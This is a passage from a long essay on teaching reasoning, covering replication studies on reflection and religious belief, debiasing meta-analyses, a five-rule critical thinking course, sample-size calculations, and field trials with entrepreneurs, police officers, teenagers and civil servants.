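Sanchez, Sundermeier and colleagues (2017), in *Direct replication of Gervais & Norenzayan (2012)*, repeated the statue experiment with 941 people and the original pictures. They found almost no difference, and the small one they found was in the opposite direction from the original result (d = 0.07). The same participants showed a familiar gambling fallacy about as strongly as expected, so they were probably paying attention.

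The pictures may not have made anyone more reflective. Sanchez and colleagues cite larger studies in which the statue, sentences and font did not improve people's scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of problems with tempting wrong answers. The font made no difference among 7,367 people. The failed replication therefore undermines the 2012 result, but it provides little evidence about the effects of actually reflecting more.

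An Argentine experiment came closer to actual teaching. *New research challenges the idea that logical thinking diminishes religious belief* (Dolan, 2026) describes how Luz Acera Martini and Esteban Freidin first tested two exercises on 455 students. Answering trick questions and then reading explanations of the biases behind them improved reflection scores, but unscrambling sentences didn't. The researchers then gave the trick-question exercise to about half of another 938 students and found no effect on religious belief.

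This result rules out a large immediate effect, but not a small one. Sanchez and colleagues cite a correlation of −0.18 between analytic thinking and religious belief. Even if reflection caused all of that, raising someone's reflection by one standard deviation would lower their belief by only 0.18. The Argentine exercise had a modest effect on reflection. Suppose it was 0.3 standard deviations:

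Expected fall in belief: 0.3 × 0.18 ≈ 0.05 standard deviations

With 938 students, a difference of up to about 0.13 could easily be chance.

Reflective thinking does seem to be correlated with disbelief in God, but only weakly. In *Reflective thinking predicts disbelief in God across 19 countries*, Ghasemi, Yilmaz and colleagues (2025) report a correlation of −0.13 between reflection and belief among 7,771 university students. That accounts for less than 2% of the variation in belief, so a teacher who learns that a student is religious has learnt almost nothing about how well the student will do on a reflection test.

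The best support for Yudkowsky's prediction comes from people who changed their minds. Byrd, Stich and Sytsma (2025) found in *Analytic atheism and analytic apostasy across cultures* that people who did better on reflection tests were more likely to have left their childhood religion. In their largest study of this, each extra correct answer out of three was associated with about a third higher odds of having left. Reflection did not predict converting to a religion. When Byrd and colleagues removed the people who had left a religion, the link between reflection and being less religious almost disappeared, so lifelong non-believers were apparently no more reflective than believers. These are correlations, and whatever makes people reflective may also make them more likely to leave.

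Reflection can also make non-believers less certain. Yilmaz and Isler (2019), in *Reflection increases belief in God through self-questioning among non-believers*, asked 603 Americans about God twice, first giving them five seconds to answer and then telling them to think for twenty seconds before answering. Of the 89 who first said that God definitely doesn't exist, 24 changed to "probably". Of the 241 who first said that God definitely exists, 19 changed to "probably". Average belief rose very slightly, from 3.55 to 3.61 on a five-point scale. Everyone answered quickly first, so being asked again may explain some of the change. But a teacher of calibration might welcome people on both sides becoming less certain, a change that Yudkowsky's survey would not count.

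### Courses that do change beliefs

Courses about pseudoscience have had clearer effects. NC State's *How Critical Thinking in the Humanities Reduces Belief in Pseudoscience* describes a study of 117 students by Anne McLaughlin and Alicia McGill. Two history classes studied historical frauds and mysteries and learnt to spot fallacies, while a psychology class learnt statistics and study design. By the end of term, the honours history students believed less in the false claims they had studied, such as Atlantis, by one point on a seven-point scale. Their belief in claims the course hadn't covered, such as that the 9/11 attacks were an inside job, fell by half a point. The other history class changed less, and the psychology class didn't change.

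The half-point fall is the kind of result Yudkowsky hoped for, but it involved subjects much closer to the lessons than religion was to his lessons. One commenter on his post argued that people are so bad at applying general lessons to particular cases that few students would apply the skills to religion unless the teacher brought it up. The psychology students fit this account, since they learnt how to design a study but kept their earlier beliefs.

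Students on a course about frauds can also guess their teacher's views on claims such as the existence of Atlantis. CIC's *Effect of Critical Thinking Education on College Students’ Unwarranted Beliefs* (2020) summarises research on a course called "Science and Nonsense", which reduced beliefs "not founded on reliable reasoning or credible data". The name may have led some students to report the beliefs they thought they ought to have, and others may have become more doubtful in general.

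### Rules for a teacher

A teacher can begin with cases that nobody has a stake in. To explain why a comparison group matters, she could ask whether a new fertiliser or a wet spring caused a good crop of tomatoes. Students can get this wrong without feeling that anyone has attacked their family or their politics.

But if skills don't easily transfer to subjects that a course leaves out, uncontroversial examples such as tomatoes aren't enough. Schmaltz and Lilienfeld (2014), in *Hauntings, homeopathy, and the Hopkinsville Goblins*, recommend using pseudoscience in class, because research suggests that presenting misconceptions and then correcting them works. A teacher who uses controversial examples should balance them. If she shows the class a bad argument for raising taxes, she can follow it with an argument for cutting them that has the same flaw.

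Lessons on strange claims should also include some that turned out to be true. *Reducing Pseudoscientific and Paranormal Beliefs in University Students* (Wilson, 2018) describes a lesson in which the teacher asks any ghost in the room to turn on a torch. The torch lights up because its plastic casing contracts as it cools and closes the circuit. It's a good demonstration, but after a term of similar ones, students could conclude that strange claims are always false. The teacher could add the example of meteorites. Many scholars dismissed reports of stones falling from the sky until thousands fell near the French town of L'Aigle in 1803.

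Wilson's students also investigate a local legend that nobody can count the same number of steps going up a certain staircase as coming down. They go to the park and count the steps themselves, so they don't have to rely on the teacher's opinion of the legend.

A second rule is to apply the same test to welcome and unwelcome claims. The teacher could give half the class a report that a four-day school week improved exam results, and the other half the same report with the result reversed. Both reports describe the same methods, so both halves should find roughly the same faults. If the second half finds twice as many, the class can compare lists and work out why. The teacher should sometimes do this with a claim she would like to be true, and tell the class so.

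The third rule is to mark students' reasoning rather than their conclusions. In an essay on whether 16-year-olds should vote, the teacher could give marks for accurate evidence, for the best case against the student's own view, and for saying what would change the student's mind. She may still favour essays she agrees with, so she could ask a colleague who takes the other side to re-mark a few of them. A gap between the average marks for "yes" and "no" essays would be a reason to check for bias, though one group may have argued better.

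The rule against prescribing conclusions can go too far. When a question has a known answer, as in Wason's number puzzle, a student's answer should count for something, however well they argue for it. Forecasts avoid much of this difficulty because the teacher doesn't know the answer either and so can't steer students towards it. Researchers could adapt Yudkowsky's five-year survey by asking former students and a control group for probabilities on a hundred events that will be settled within the year, then comparing the two groups' Brier scores. This would test the students' reasoning without measuring whether they had come to agree with their teacher.

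### How a group prescribes conclusions by accident

A group can push its members towards a conclusion through its examples, even if nobody intends it. Yudkowsky said his existing posts covered many of the topics for his imaginary course, "not avoiding all mention of religion, but it could be done". Readers of the real posts therefore learned which belief the method was supposed to undermine. One of them, who started reading at 12, later called the blog one of the main reasons for giving up Christianity. This account cannot show whether the method or the examples led to the change.

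Status also influences what people say and believe. Yudkowsky imagined a world in which scientists would feel too much "pity and concern" for a religious colleague to award them a Nobel Prize. A religious reader might find that a good reason to keep quiet or change their mind, without having seen any new evidence about God.

Selection also shapes these communities, because some people never join and others leave. When some readers of the post said how much the blog had changed their thinking, another replied, "Unrepresentative sample." The commenter thought people who weren't already keen on rationality wouldn't have started reading. In the 2013 rerun of *Raising the Sanity Waterline*, a discussion thread on LessWrong, one atheist described taking a dyslexic sister to a humanist meeting, where a speaker called religion a mental disorder and compared it to dyslexia, which upset her. The same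 commenter complained that most atheist groups they had come across shut out open conservatives.

Selection can produce a consensus even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 1,000 people try a forum, and 200 of them hold an unusual view. If 60% of those 200 stay, but only 10% of the other 800 do, the forum ends up with 120 members who hold the view and 80 who don't. The share who hold it has risen from 20% to 60%, and a survey of members would make it look as though the forum had persuaded people.

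### Agreement about AI

Many people in the rationalist communities believe that advanced AI could cause human extinction. A critic can point out that this belief was there from the start. Yudkowsky, the founder, set out to teach reasoning partly because he thought research on AI safety needed it, so the belief preceded the teaching and helped motivate it. His posts supplied the examples, and people who took the danger seriously had more reason to join and stay than people who found it silly.

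A defender can reply that none of this makes the belief false. Someone might found a navigation school because ships keep hitting a reef, and would expect its graduates to believe in the reef. That seems right, but the graduates' belief is extra evidence only if they have seen the reef themselves or at least checked the chart. If a thousand people accept the danger because they found the same few essays convincing, their agreement is closer to one source repeated than to a thousand separate investigations.

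Some people outside the communities also think AI could be very dangerous. In 2023, the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Their support is better evidence of the danger than support from another hundred forum members would be, though it isn't fully independent if they had come across arguments that the communities helped to spread. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with them, thinks such fears are badly exaggerated. Since experts disagree, a rationality course shouldn't treat belief or disbelief in the danger as a sign that a student has learnt to think.

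The communities could find out how much of their agreement comes from selection by asking newcomers how likely they think an AI catastrophe is, then asking them again a year later, including those who have left. They could also look at how members treat dissent. LessWrong lets readers vote on a comment's overall quality separately from whether they agree with it. If well-argued comments that play down the danger regularly score high on quality and low on agreement, members are judging the reasoning separately from the conclusion.

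## Designing a reasoning course and testing whether it worked

Many lessons about bias consist of descriptions of bias. Fischhoff (1982), in *Debiasing*, reviewed attempts to reduce overconfidence and hindsight bias, which is the tendency to feel, once you know how something turned out, that you would have predicted it. He distinguished four strategies, each of which takes more work than the one before:

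1. Warn people about the bias.
2. Tell them which way it usually pushes their judgement, and how far.
3. Give each person feedback on their own judgements.
4. Train them at length, with coaching as well as feedback.

If Dana is overconfident, a teacher could first tell her that people often misjudge how much they know, then that claims people make with 90% confidence tend to come true much less often than that. Next, the teacher could show her that only seven of the ten claims she made with 90% confidence came true. Finally, Dana could spend weeks making claims and scoring them. In the studies Fischhoff reviewed, the first three strategies achieved little, and even long training brought only moderate improvement.

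Fischhoff was studying the biases as well as trying to correct them. *Debiasing* compares such attempts to engineers loading a design until it breaks, to learn where they can trust it. But the four strategies also make a reasonable lesson plan. According to Sellier and colleagues, the detective game that reduced confirmation bias uses all of them.

### Teaching a rule instead of a bias

In the 1980s, the psychologist Richard Nisbett and his colleagues taught people statistical rules that would prevent certain mistakes. One was the law of large numbers, the principle that larger random samples tend to resemble the population more closely. If 70% of the gumballs in a big urn are blue and the rest are red, a random handful of five will contain more red than blue about 16% of the time, compared with less than 2% for a scoop of 25.

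Many psychologists doubted that people could carry an abstract rule like this from one subject to another. In *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*, Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986) gave some people four pages about sampling, illustrated with gumballs. They showed others how to apply the rule to three everyday problems about things that anyone can measure. Everyone then wrote answers to 18 new problems.

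In one problem, Keith plays two slot machines for a couple of minutes a day. He wins on one and loses on the other, so he decides that an old man who has played both for years is wrong about which machine is the better bet. People got full marks if they explained that Keith had seen far fewer plays than the old man.

Both kinds of lesson made people reason statistically more often and more competently. People who had seen only the three worked examples improved just as much on other kinds of problem, including those about personal taste, such as which college a student would like.

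Fong and colleagues took two precautions that any teacher could copy. The person who marked the answers did not know who had received which training. They also included three problems, out of 18, in which the sample was large but badly biased. Anyone who complained that one of these samples was too small had learnt to repeat the rule about small samples without thinking.

However, people in the trained groups also read that the law of large numbers might help with many of the problems, a hint they wouldn't get when playing a real slot machine. In the last experiment, the researchers gave no such hint. They telephoned students on a statistics course, some at the start of term and some at the end, for what sounded like a survey about sport. One question was why baseball's best newcomers often do worse in their second season.

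The statistical answer is regression to the mean. An outstanding season usually takes luck as well as skill, and the luck is unlikely to be as good next time. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Education and a Civil Society* applies the same idea to a woman called Catherine, who is disappointed when she goes back to restaurants that served her a superb meal.

The course helped students modestly with the sports questions. *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases*, by Bishop, Feltz and Conway, reports gains on two of these questions of d = 0.48 and 0.42 for using the idea they had been taught at all, and 0.26 and 0.40 for using it well. These gains are more impressive than they look, because the students did not know that anyone was testing what they had learnt.

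Some longer courses of study teach such rules too. In *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning*, Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett found large improvements in statistical reasoning among graduate students of psychology and medicine, but none among chemistry students. Psychologists and doctors constantly have to draw conclusions from variable evidence about people, which chemists can usually avoid. The students chose their own subjects, so the comparison is only suggestive.

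An average score can also rise while most students reason as they did before. Fong and Nisbett (1991) reported that a lesson on the law of large numbers still helped people two weeks later, even on a subject it hadn't covered. Ploger and Wilson (1991), in *Statistical Reasoning*, accepted that the improvement was real but pointed out that most of the trained students did not apply the rule to the problems.

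### The average of many trials

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) covers 54 randomised trials with 10,941 participants. Its main estimate combines 160 results from 41 of the trials. On average, trained students committed biases less often than students in control groups (g = 0.26, 95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.39).

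If scores follow a bell curve, the average trained student would do better than about 60% of untrained students (56% and 65% at the two ends of the interval). In a trained class of 30, about 18 students would score above the untrained average, instead of 15. A teacher without a control group would probably not notice the difference.

The real average may be smaller. Swaryandini and colleagues judged every trial to have an unclear or high risk of bias, meaning a flaw that could distort the result, such as weaker students dropping out of one group. They also found some risk that researchers had published successful trials more readily than failures, which would inflate the average.

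*Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?*, a post by two of the reviewers, reports that educational games outperformed lectures, and that courses on several biases did better than courses on one. Michael Noetel, who worked on the review, told EducationHQ that the classic university lecture was "almost the worst-case scenario", because students make no judgements and so get no feedback.

Overconfidence responded well to training. Swaryandini suggests in *Change my mind* (University of Queensland, 2025) that people keep believing a DIY job will take a weekend because nobody tells them otherwise. Confirmation bias hardly changed. The representativeness heuristic, which is judging how likely something is by how typical it looks, also resisted training. For example, someone who hears that a stranger is shy and tidy may guess that he is a librarian, although there are many more shy, tidy shop assistants.

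In the paper itself, Swaryandini and colleagues are more cautious about teaching methods, and call for research into which work best. Trials of games may have covered different biases, lasted longer or used easier tests than trials of lectures. Assigning students at random to one format or the other gives a fairer comparison. In most experiments of this kind that Korteling and colleagues reviewed, games matched or beat videos. But in one, a game did no better than a slideshow, and only students who used both kept their full improvement after four weeks. A teacher may therefore do best to explain a bias briefly and spend the rest of the lesson on practice.

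### Five rules in one term

Bishop and colleagues report much larger gains from a critical thinking course at an American state university. Among other things, the course taught five rules:

- Causal rule: don't infer a cause from a correlation alone.
- Regression rule: expect extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones.
- Sunk cost rule: ignore money, time and effort that you can't get back.
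- Opportunity cost rule: compare an option with the best alternative.
- Gambler's fallacy rule: don't expect a run of heads to make tails more likely.

The teacher introduced each rule with a case that most people get right. In the case for the opportunity cost rule, someone who may choose one of three envelopes finds $5 in the first and takes it without looking in the others. Students could easily see what was wrong, put the rule into words and agree to it in front of the class. Bishop and colleagues call this the commitment phase. They gave students a slogan for each rule, such as "If something impresses, it probably regresses".

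The recognition phase lasted for the rest of the term. Students practised on harder cases, with the rules mixed together so that they couldn't guess the right one from the day's topic. A student who would never blame her acne on one bar of chocolate might still judge capital punishment by her politics and a fitness regime by her own experience, although the causal rule applies to both. When students missed a rule, the teacher reminded them of the easy case and let them find the contradiction themselves.

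This fits what Nisbett's group had found about untrained people. In one study, slightly more than half of their answers about subjects like sport and exam results used statistical ideas, but only about a quarter of their answers about personal judgements did. People often already know the right rule but don't see that it applies.

To test the course, the researchers compared 113 students in two critical thinking classes with 284 in three other introductory philosophy classes, which did not teach the rules. At the start and end of term, students read short arguments and rated how much reason the facts gave them to accept the conclusion, from 1 ("no reason") to 7 ("very strong reason"). In the causal question, Moldova passes a law against crime, crime falls by 3% in two years, and the conclusion is that the law worked.

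Students also rated two sound arguments, to check whether they had just become more doubtful. One was the Moldovan story with the added detail that crime had fallen by only 1% in similar countries without the law. The table shows the average ratings. The correct rating is low for the five faulty arguments and at least 4 for the two sound ones.

| Argument | Trained: start, end | Untrained: start, end | Reported d |
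|---|---|---|---|
| Causal rule | 4.34, 2.73 | 4.54, 4.65 | 0.91 |
| Regression rule | 4.52, 2.04 | 4.74, 4.96 | 1.42 |
| Sunk cost rule | 5.37, 1.41 | 5.53, 5.55 | 2.01 |
| Opportunity cost rule | 5.38, 2.24 | 5.38, 5.65 | 1.35 |
| Gambler's fallacy rule | 2.19, 2.15 | 2.30, 2.66 | 0.18 |
| Sound causal argument | 4.21, 3.97 | 4.15, 4.24 | 0.15 |
| Sound argument about a contract | 6.10, 5.88 | 6.17, 6.12 | 0.08 |

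Trained students became much harder to persuade with four of the faulty arguments, but hardly any harder to persuade with the sound ones. Bishop and colleagues think the gambler's fallacy question was too easy to leave room for improvement. That may not be the whole explanation, because the gambler's fallacy was also the only error of its type that the slideshow and the game did not reduce.

The reported effect sizes come from a test comparing how much the two groups changed. The simple gap between the groups at the end of term is larger, at about 1.3 standard deviations for the causal rule and 2.8 for sunk costs.

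### Why the gains may be smaller than they look

Students chose their own classes, and those who sign up for critical thinking may be keener to learn it. The two groups began with similar scores, though, so the trained students weren't already better at the test. A more serious problem is that one of the researchers taught the critical thinking classes, so it's unclear from this study whether another teacher would get the same results with the same lessons.

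The test also followed the teaching closely. It had one question per rule, and students answered the same questions at the start and end of term, so part of what they learnt may have been which answers the teacher wanted. In the opportunity cost question, signing a contract will lose you $50,000. The approved answer is that the loss is at best a weak reason not to sign, since the alternatives might be worse. But people can usually decline to sign any contract, so an untrained student who saw a strong reason to refuse was not obviously making a mistake.

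The checks on general doubt are also incomplete, because neither involved sunk costs, where the effect was largest. In the sunk cost question, a man has paid a non-refundable $500 deposit on a beach house, then realises he would prefer the mountains. The deposit is no reason to go to the beach, but if the mountain resort would cost him another $500, that would be a reason. A student who had learnt to dismiss every mention of money would wrongly ignore the new cost.

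Sixteen months later, 94 of the students answered new questions in the same format. Only 28 of them had taken the critical thinking course. Those 28 still rated the faulty arguments lower than the other students did on the same four rules, by 1.1 to 2.6 points. Bishop and colleagues say that effects above d = 0.80 lasted, but their figures combine the delayed test with the earlier ones. On the delayed test alone, the gap was about 0.6 standard deviations for the regression rule and 1.0 to 1.5 for the other three.

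The 28 students also gave a sound argument for a health policy an average rating of 5.57, compared with 6.27 among the others. With so few students, the difference could be chance, or it could reflect a small amount of lasting general doubt. About a quarter of each group came back, and the trained students who did may have been the ones who enjoyed the course most.

Bishop and colleagues also mention an earlier study of 147 trained students and 248 others, which found improvement on the same four rules up to 19 weeks after the course. The gains therefore seem repeatable, at least in that department.

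### How long training lasts and how far it carries

Few researchers wait as long as 16 months. Korteling and colleagues screened 52 studies and kept the 12 that tested people at least two weeks after training or observed their behaviour in a different, realistic setting. All 12 had a delayed test, but the longest delay was 12 weeks, and only one, the study with the racing case, also had a realistic setting. They concluded that there was not enough evidence that such training substantially helps people make better decisions in real life, and they wanted studies lasting at least a year.

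The study in which learning definitions did not clearly reduce any single bias is the one study of the 12 that supports the idea behind the recognition phase. Other people in that study practised seeing analogies between situations in which the same bias occurs, and four weeks later they had improved on a combined score for four statistical errors. Of this group, 58% said they remembered making a decision differently because of the training, compared with 32% of those who had learnt definitions. People's memories of their own improvement are weak evidence, but here they are consistent with the test results.

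The educational psychologist John Sweller sees no evidence that any teaching method gives people a general skill of critical thinking. He told EducationHQ that people can think critically about something because they "have a lot of knowledge about it". In the telephone survey, however, a statistics course changed how students explained sport, which counts against the strongest version of this view. Sweller is probably right that knowledge helps people see where a rule applies. Omar could use the regression rule on the capsule trial only because he knew that people tend to join such trials when their headaches are unusually bad.

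### Critical thinking, argument maps and philosophy

Courses in critical thinking usually teach students to analyse arguments in general. In 2015, Philip Abrami and colleagues pooled 341 results from such teaching and found an average effect of 0.30, about as modest as the 0.26 for lessons on bias. Discussion, realistic problems and individual mentoring seemed to help. Many of these studies did not assign students at random, so the similarity between the two figures does not make either much more certain.

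In argument mapping, a more specific method, students draw an argument as a diagram, with the conclusion at the top and the reasons and objections beneath it. On a map of Priya's post, "The bus lane is driving customers away" would go at the top. The shoe seller's lost trade would go beneath it as a reason, and the possibility that the other two shops had given notice before March would go there as an objection. Someone who draws this can see that the post relies heavily on one shopkeeper.

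In a 2018 study by Simon Cullen and colleagues, first-year students at Princeton spent a seminar drawing diagrams of arguments. Their scores on logical reasoning questions from the American law school admission test improved by about 0.7 standard deviations more than a comparison group's. People with no connection to the course wrote the test, which makes it more convincing than Bishop's in that respect. But the students were not randomly assigned, and they also practised a lot with feedback, which might have worked just as well without the diagrams.

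Philosophy departments often advertise their subject as training in how to think. In 2025, Michael Prinzing and Michael Vazquez reported that American philosophy students did better on tests of verbal and logical reasoning than students of other subjects, after allowing for differences between the students when they entered university. That adjustment makes it less likely that philosophy students did better only because the subject attracts good reasoners, but it can't rule out that philosophy attracts people who would have improved faster anyway.

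Other evidence on philosophy is mixed. Bishop and colleagues cite a controlled study in which a philosophy course made students rely less on intuition, and research in which professional philosophers showed biases similar to other people's. In their own study, the 284 students in the comparison group studied philosophy for a term and did not improve on any of the five rules. Philosophy may well make people better at following an argument, but students seem to need direct teaching to learn to ignore sunk costs.

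### Judging a course

Anyone deciding whether to believe in a reasoning course, including the person who teaches it, can ask five questions:

1. Who were the students compared with? The best comparison is with people whom chance assigned to a different course of about the same length.
2. Did the markers know who had taken the course? This matters most for essays and other open answers, where a hopeful marker can be generous.
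3. Were the problems unfamiliar? Ideally, someone who has not seen the lessons writes them, and students sit the test without any hint of what it is for.
4. How long after the course did students take the test? A few months is much more informative than the last day of class.
5. Did anyone look at real decisions? After lessons on sunk costs, for example, a researcher could check whether students cancel subscriptions they no longer use.

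None of the three studies in the table would pass on every question.

| | Fong's laboratory lessons | Bishop's course | Sellier's detective game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Untrained people | Students who chose other classes | Students who chose later sessions |
| Marking | Marker did not know who was trained | Students chose a number | Students chose to race or withdraw |
| Problems | New, but with a hint | Same format as before | New, in another teacher's class |
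| Longest delay | None | 16 months | 52 days |
| Real decisions | No | No | No |

A course can fail some of these tests and still be good, but its teacher should try to run them before concluding whether it works.

### How many students a trial needs

A trial also has to be large enough. Its power is the chance that it will detect an effect that really exists, and researchers usually aim for 80%. Suppose a teacher has n students in each of two groups and measures scores in standard deviations. Chance alone makes the gap between the groups vary from trial to trial, with a standard deviation of √(2/n). By the usual standard, the gap counts as statistically significant if it is more than 1.96 times that amount. To have an 80% chance of getting over this line, the true effect must be a further 0.84 times that amount above it:

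d = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/n), so n = 2 × 2.8² ÷ d²

For d = 0.26: n = 15.68 ÷ 0.0676, or about 232 students in each group.

Detecting an effect of 0.8 standard deviations would take only about 25 students in each group. But a teacher who expects the average effect and compares 30 trained students with 30 untrained ones has only about a 17% chance of detecting it. Her result would be significant only if the measured difference exceeded 0.5, roughly twice the true effect, so any significant result would overstate how well the course worked. If journals publish mainly the successes, published small trials will make weak courses look strong.

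Testing students before the course as well as after it can reduce the number of students needed. If the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the first score lowers the number to about 120 in each group, because much of the variation between students existed before the course.

Assigning whole classes instead of individual students increases the number of students needed. Students in a class share a teacher and influence one another, so 25 of them provide less information than 25 students from different classes. If differences between classes account for 10% of the variation in scores, the teacher would need 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4 times as many students. That is about 790 students, or 32 classes, in each group. Bishop and colleagues had two classes in one group and three in the other.

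A delayed test also needs extra students, to allow for those who don't return. If only a quarter return, as in Bishop's study, each group has to start with about 930 students to finish with 232. Few teachers could manage this alone, but they could share the work. If eight teachers used the same lessons and test, and each randomly assigned 60 students, half to the course and half to something else, they would have 240 in each group. They could also try to persuade more students to come back.

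## Whether training changes decisions at work and in daily life

The business students in Sellier's experiment lost nothing if they chose to race an imaginary car in cold weather, whereas founders who close a company or police officers who arrest someone face real consequences. Researchers have studied how a few groups of trained people make decisions of this second kind, or close to it.

### Founders who test their business ideas

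In 2016, researchers in Milan offered a free business course to 116 founders of young firms and taught half of them, chosen at random, to treat their ideas as hypotheses. They published the results in 2020. *A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2024) combines that trial with three later ones, covering 759 firms in total.

Both groups had the same instructors, attended the same number of sessions and learnt the same tools, including customer surveys and a one-page chart of how a firm makes its money. The control group used the tools however they liked. Instructors asked founders in the other group to explain why their idea should work, derive predictions from the explanation and test them with the surveys or an experiment. One of these founders sold electronics and believed that customers cared about fixing a problem, not about technical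 details. He advertised some memory cards as solutions for particular devices, and they sold much better than the cards he advertised as products.

Research assistants then phoned the founders about every four weeks, for nine months in London and up to 16 months elsewhere. The table shows the estimated effects of the training. A radical pivot is a major change in what a firm offers or whom it sells to.

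| Trial | Firms | Chance of closing the project | Radical pivots per firm | Revenue per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milan, 2016 | 116 | +3.5 points | +0.26 | +€10,799 |
| Milan, 2017 | 250 | +9.6 points | +0.01 | +€1,517 |
| Turin, 2018 | 132 | +15.8 points | −0.47 | +€3,254 |
| London, 2019 | 261 | +9.7 points | −0.04 | +€12,228 |
| All four | 759 | +9.8 points | −0.05 | +€6,999 |

The result for closures is the most solid. About a third of the founders closed their projects, and trained founders were more likely to do so in every trial. The result for pivots, one of the main findings in 2020, disappeared. In the combined data, trained founders were more likely to pivot exactly once and less likely to pivot more than twice, but Camuffo and colleagues developed their explanation for this pattern after seeing it. FORRT's *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making*, an entry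 in an online atlas of replications, nevertheless lists the 2024 paper as a successful replication. It is the only one listed and comes from the original team.

The gain in revenue is doubtful. Most of these firms earned little or nothing, while one took in almost €1.5 million, which alone raised its group's average by about €3,900. With revenues this spread out, chance alone would typically move the gap between the groups by about €6,000, by the formula in the previous section. Camuffo and colleagues found the gain statistically significant by a method that allows for shared instructors, but a gap of €7,000 would not take much luck. For closures, the same formula gives about 3.4 points, so the difference of 9.8 points is much harder to attribute to chance.

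Nobody can observe how the closed firms would have done, so we can't tell whether the extra closures were good decisions. Camuffo and colleagues suggest that the training helped founders search for better ideas and raised the standard an idea had to meet before they would commit to it. In signal detection terms, these effects are better sensitivity and a stricter criterion, and the researchers think the stricter criterion explains the closures. Average revenue did not fall, as it might have if trained founders had been abandoning their best businesses.

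### Police officers who look for another explanation

In *A Cognitive View of Policing*, Dube, MacArthur and Shah (2023) tested a course that teaches police officers to consider other explanations for what they see before acting on the first one that occurs to them. For example, if an officer shouts at a teenager for throwing a bottle into the street and the teenager runs, the officer may conclude that he is guilty of something worse than littering, when he may only be scared.

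They randomly assigned 1,059 of 2,070 Chicago officers to the course, which took 16 hours over four sessions. The other officers took different police courses to meet the same annual training requirement. The sessions were usually several weeks apart, so officers could try out the lessons on duty and discuss them at the next session.

In one exercise, officers described an encounter using only what a camera would have recorded, so they could say that a man refused to produce identification but not that he was disrespectful. Priya separated observation from inference in the same way in her first rewrite, but officers have to do it while someone is shouting at them. They also practised in a simulator, speaking to life-sized figures on a screen, and trainers asked them afterwards what else could have explained each person's behaviour.

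Over the next four months, trained officers used non-lethal force 23% less often than the control group. They also made 23% fewer arrests for offences such as disorderly conduct or disobeying an officer, where an irritated officer can often choose whether to arrest someone. The control group used force 38 times a month for every 1,000 officers. At that rate, the officers assigned to the course would have used force roughly 160 times in four months, so the reduction amounts to about 38 fewer incidents.

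Trained officers were about as active as the others in work such as making traffic stops and recovering guns, and they lost fewer days to injury. Arrests of Black people fell by 11%, with no clear change for other groups, although the course contained little about race.

In a simulator test, trained officers were more likely than other officers to shoot at people who posed a deadly threat, but no more likely to shoot at people who didn't. They seemed better at identifying threats, not merely more reluctant to act, which could also have reduced force and arrests. However, they had also had more practice with the simulator. In another task, officers judged from photographs of ambiguous scenes whether someone was committing a crime. Trained officers remembered more details that counted against their own conclusion than other officers did, and just as many that supported it.

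Officers themselves fill in the forms that record force, which is the main weakness in the field data. The course might have changed what they reported, although an arrest is harder to leave out, and arrests fell by the same percentage. The effects also seem to fade. Over the full year, the reductions were 12% for force and 18% for these arrests, and the data are too noisy to show when the effects began to weaken. Dube and colleagues conclude that officers would need refresher sessions.

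### Teenagers who ask what situation they are in

Becoming a Man is a programme for boys in poor neighbourhoods of Chicago. In its first exercise, a boy has 30 seconds to get a ball from his partner, and almost everyone tries to take it by force. The group leader then points out that nobody asked for the ball. The partners usually say "it's just a stupid ball" and they would have handed it over if asked.

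Leaders want boys to notice when a reaction that protects them on the street will get them into trouble elsewhere, for example when a teacher yells at them to be quiet. They don't tell boys never to fight, because looking like an easy victim is dangerous in some of these neighbourhoods.

*Thinking, Fast and Slow?* (Heller, Shah and colleagues, 2015) reports two randomised trials in schools. The first, with 2,740 boys, offered up to 27 weekly sessions in one year, and the second, with 2,064, offered up to 45 over two years. Boys in the control groups had no equivalent programme. About half of those offered a place attended at least once. By the end of the programme, participation had reduced arrests by 28% in the first trial, with a 45% reduction in arrests for violent crime. In the second trial, the reductions were 35% and 50%.

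In the first trial, the only one with later data, the effect on arrests did not outlast the programme. But participants were six to nine percentage points more likely to finish high school. This might mean their reasoning had changed permanently, or just that a calmer year at school had kept them on course to graduate.

It is hard to say how much of this came from learning to reflect. The boys also got regular contact with a supportive adult, relaxation exercises, visits to colleges and, in some cases, sport. Heller and colleagues found no sign in school surveys that mentoring or greater self-control explained the results, but fewer than half of the boys in the first trial had answered the surveys. In a third trial, at a juvenile detention centre, a similar programme cut returns to the centre by 21%, but the units that ran it also introduced rewards for good behaviour and required their staff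 to have more education.

The best evidence on reflection comes from a game played by about half the boys in the second trial. Each boy believed that a classmate had treated him unfairly and had a chance to retaliate. Boys in the programme took 80% longer to decide than the others, but retaliated about as much. The Chicago police officers, by contrast, interpreted their photographs faster after training. So slower thinking probably doesn't explain why both programmes worked. The programmes were more alike in teaching people to look for a second explanation of someone else's behaviour.

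### Officials who learn to weigh causal evidence

*Training Policymakers in Econometrics* (Mehmood, Naseer and Chen, 2021) studied about 200 people entering Pakistan's senior civil service. A lottery gave some of them *Mastering 'Metrics*, an introduction to telling causes from correlations, and gave the rest a self-help book. Both groups had to write two essays about their book, watch a lecture by one of its authors and discuss how to use it at work. The comparison group therefore put in about as much effort as the trained group, but on a different subject.

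Six months after receiving the books, the officials chose between treating children for intestinal worms and building computer labs in a small town's schools, a choice similar officials faced at the time. They then read a summary of a randomised trial in which people treated for worms as children earned 13% more per hour 20 years later, and chose again. Among officials trained in causal evidence, support for deworming rose from 40% to 80%. The other officials did not respond to the trial.

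Trained officials also scored 0.5 to 0.8 standard deviations higher in the academy's regular assessments of research methods and public policy. The researchers had not requested these assessments, so the officials weren't simply trying to please the researchers, who had recommended the computer labs.

However, the officials chose between the policies in a questionnaire, and their choice did not commit them to carrying out either one. The questionnaire also included only one trial, with an encouraging result. An official who had learnt to weigh evidence would probably have moved towards deworming, but so would one who had learnt to favour whatever a randomised trial supports. Mehmood and colleagues could have distinguished between these officials by also showing them a trial too small or badly run to deserve much weight.

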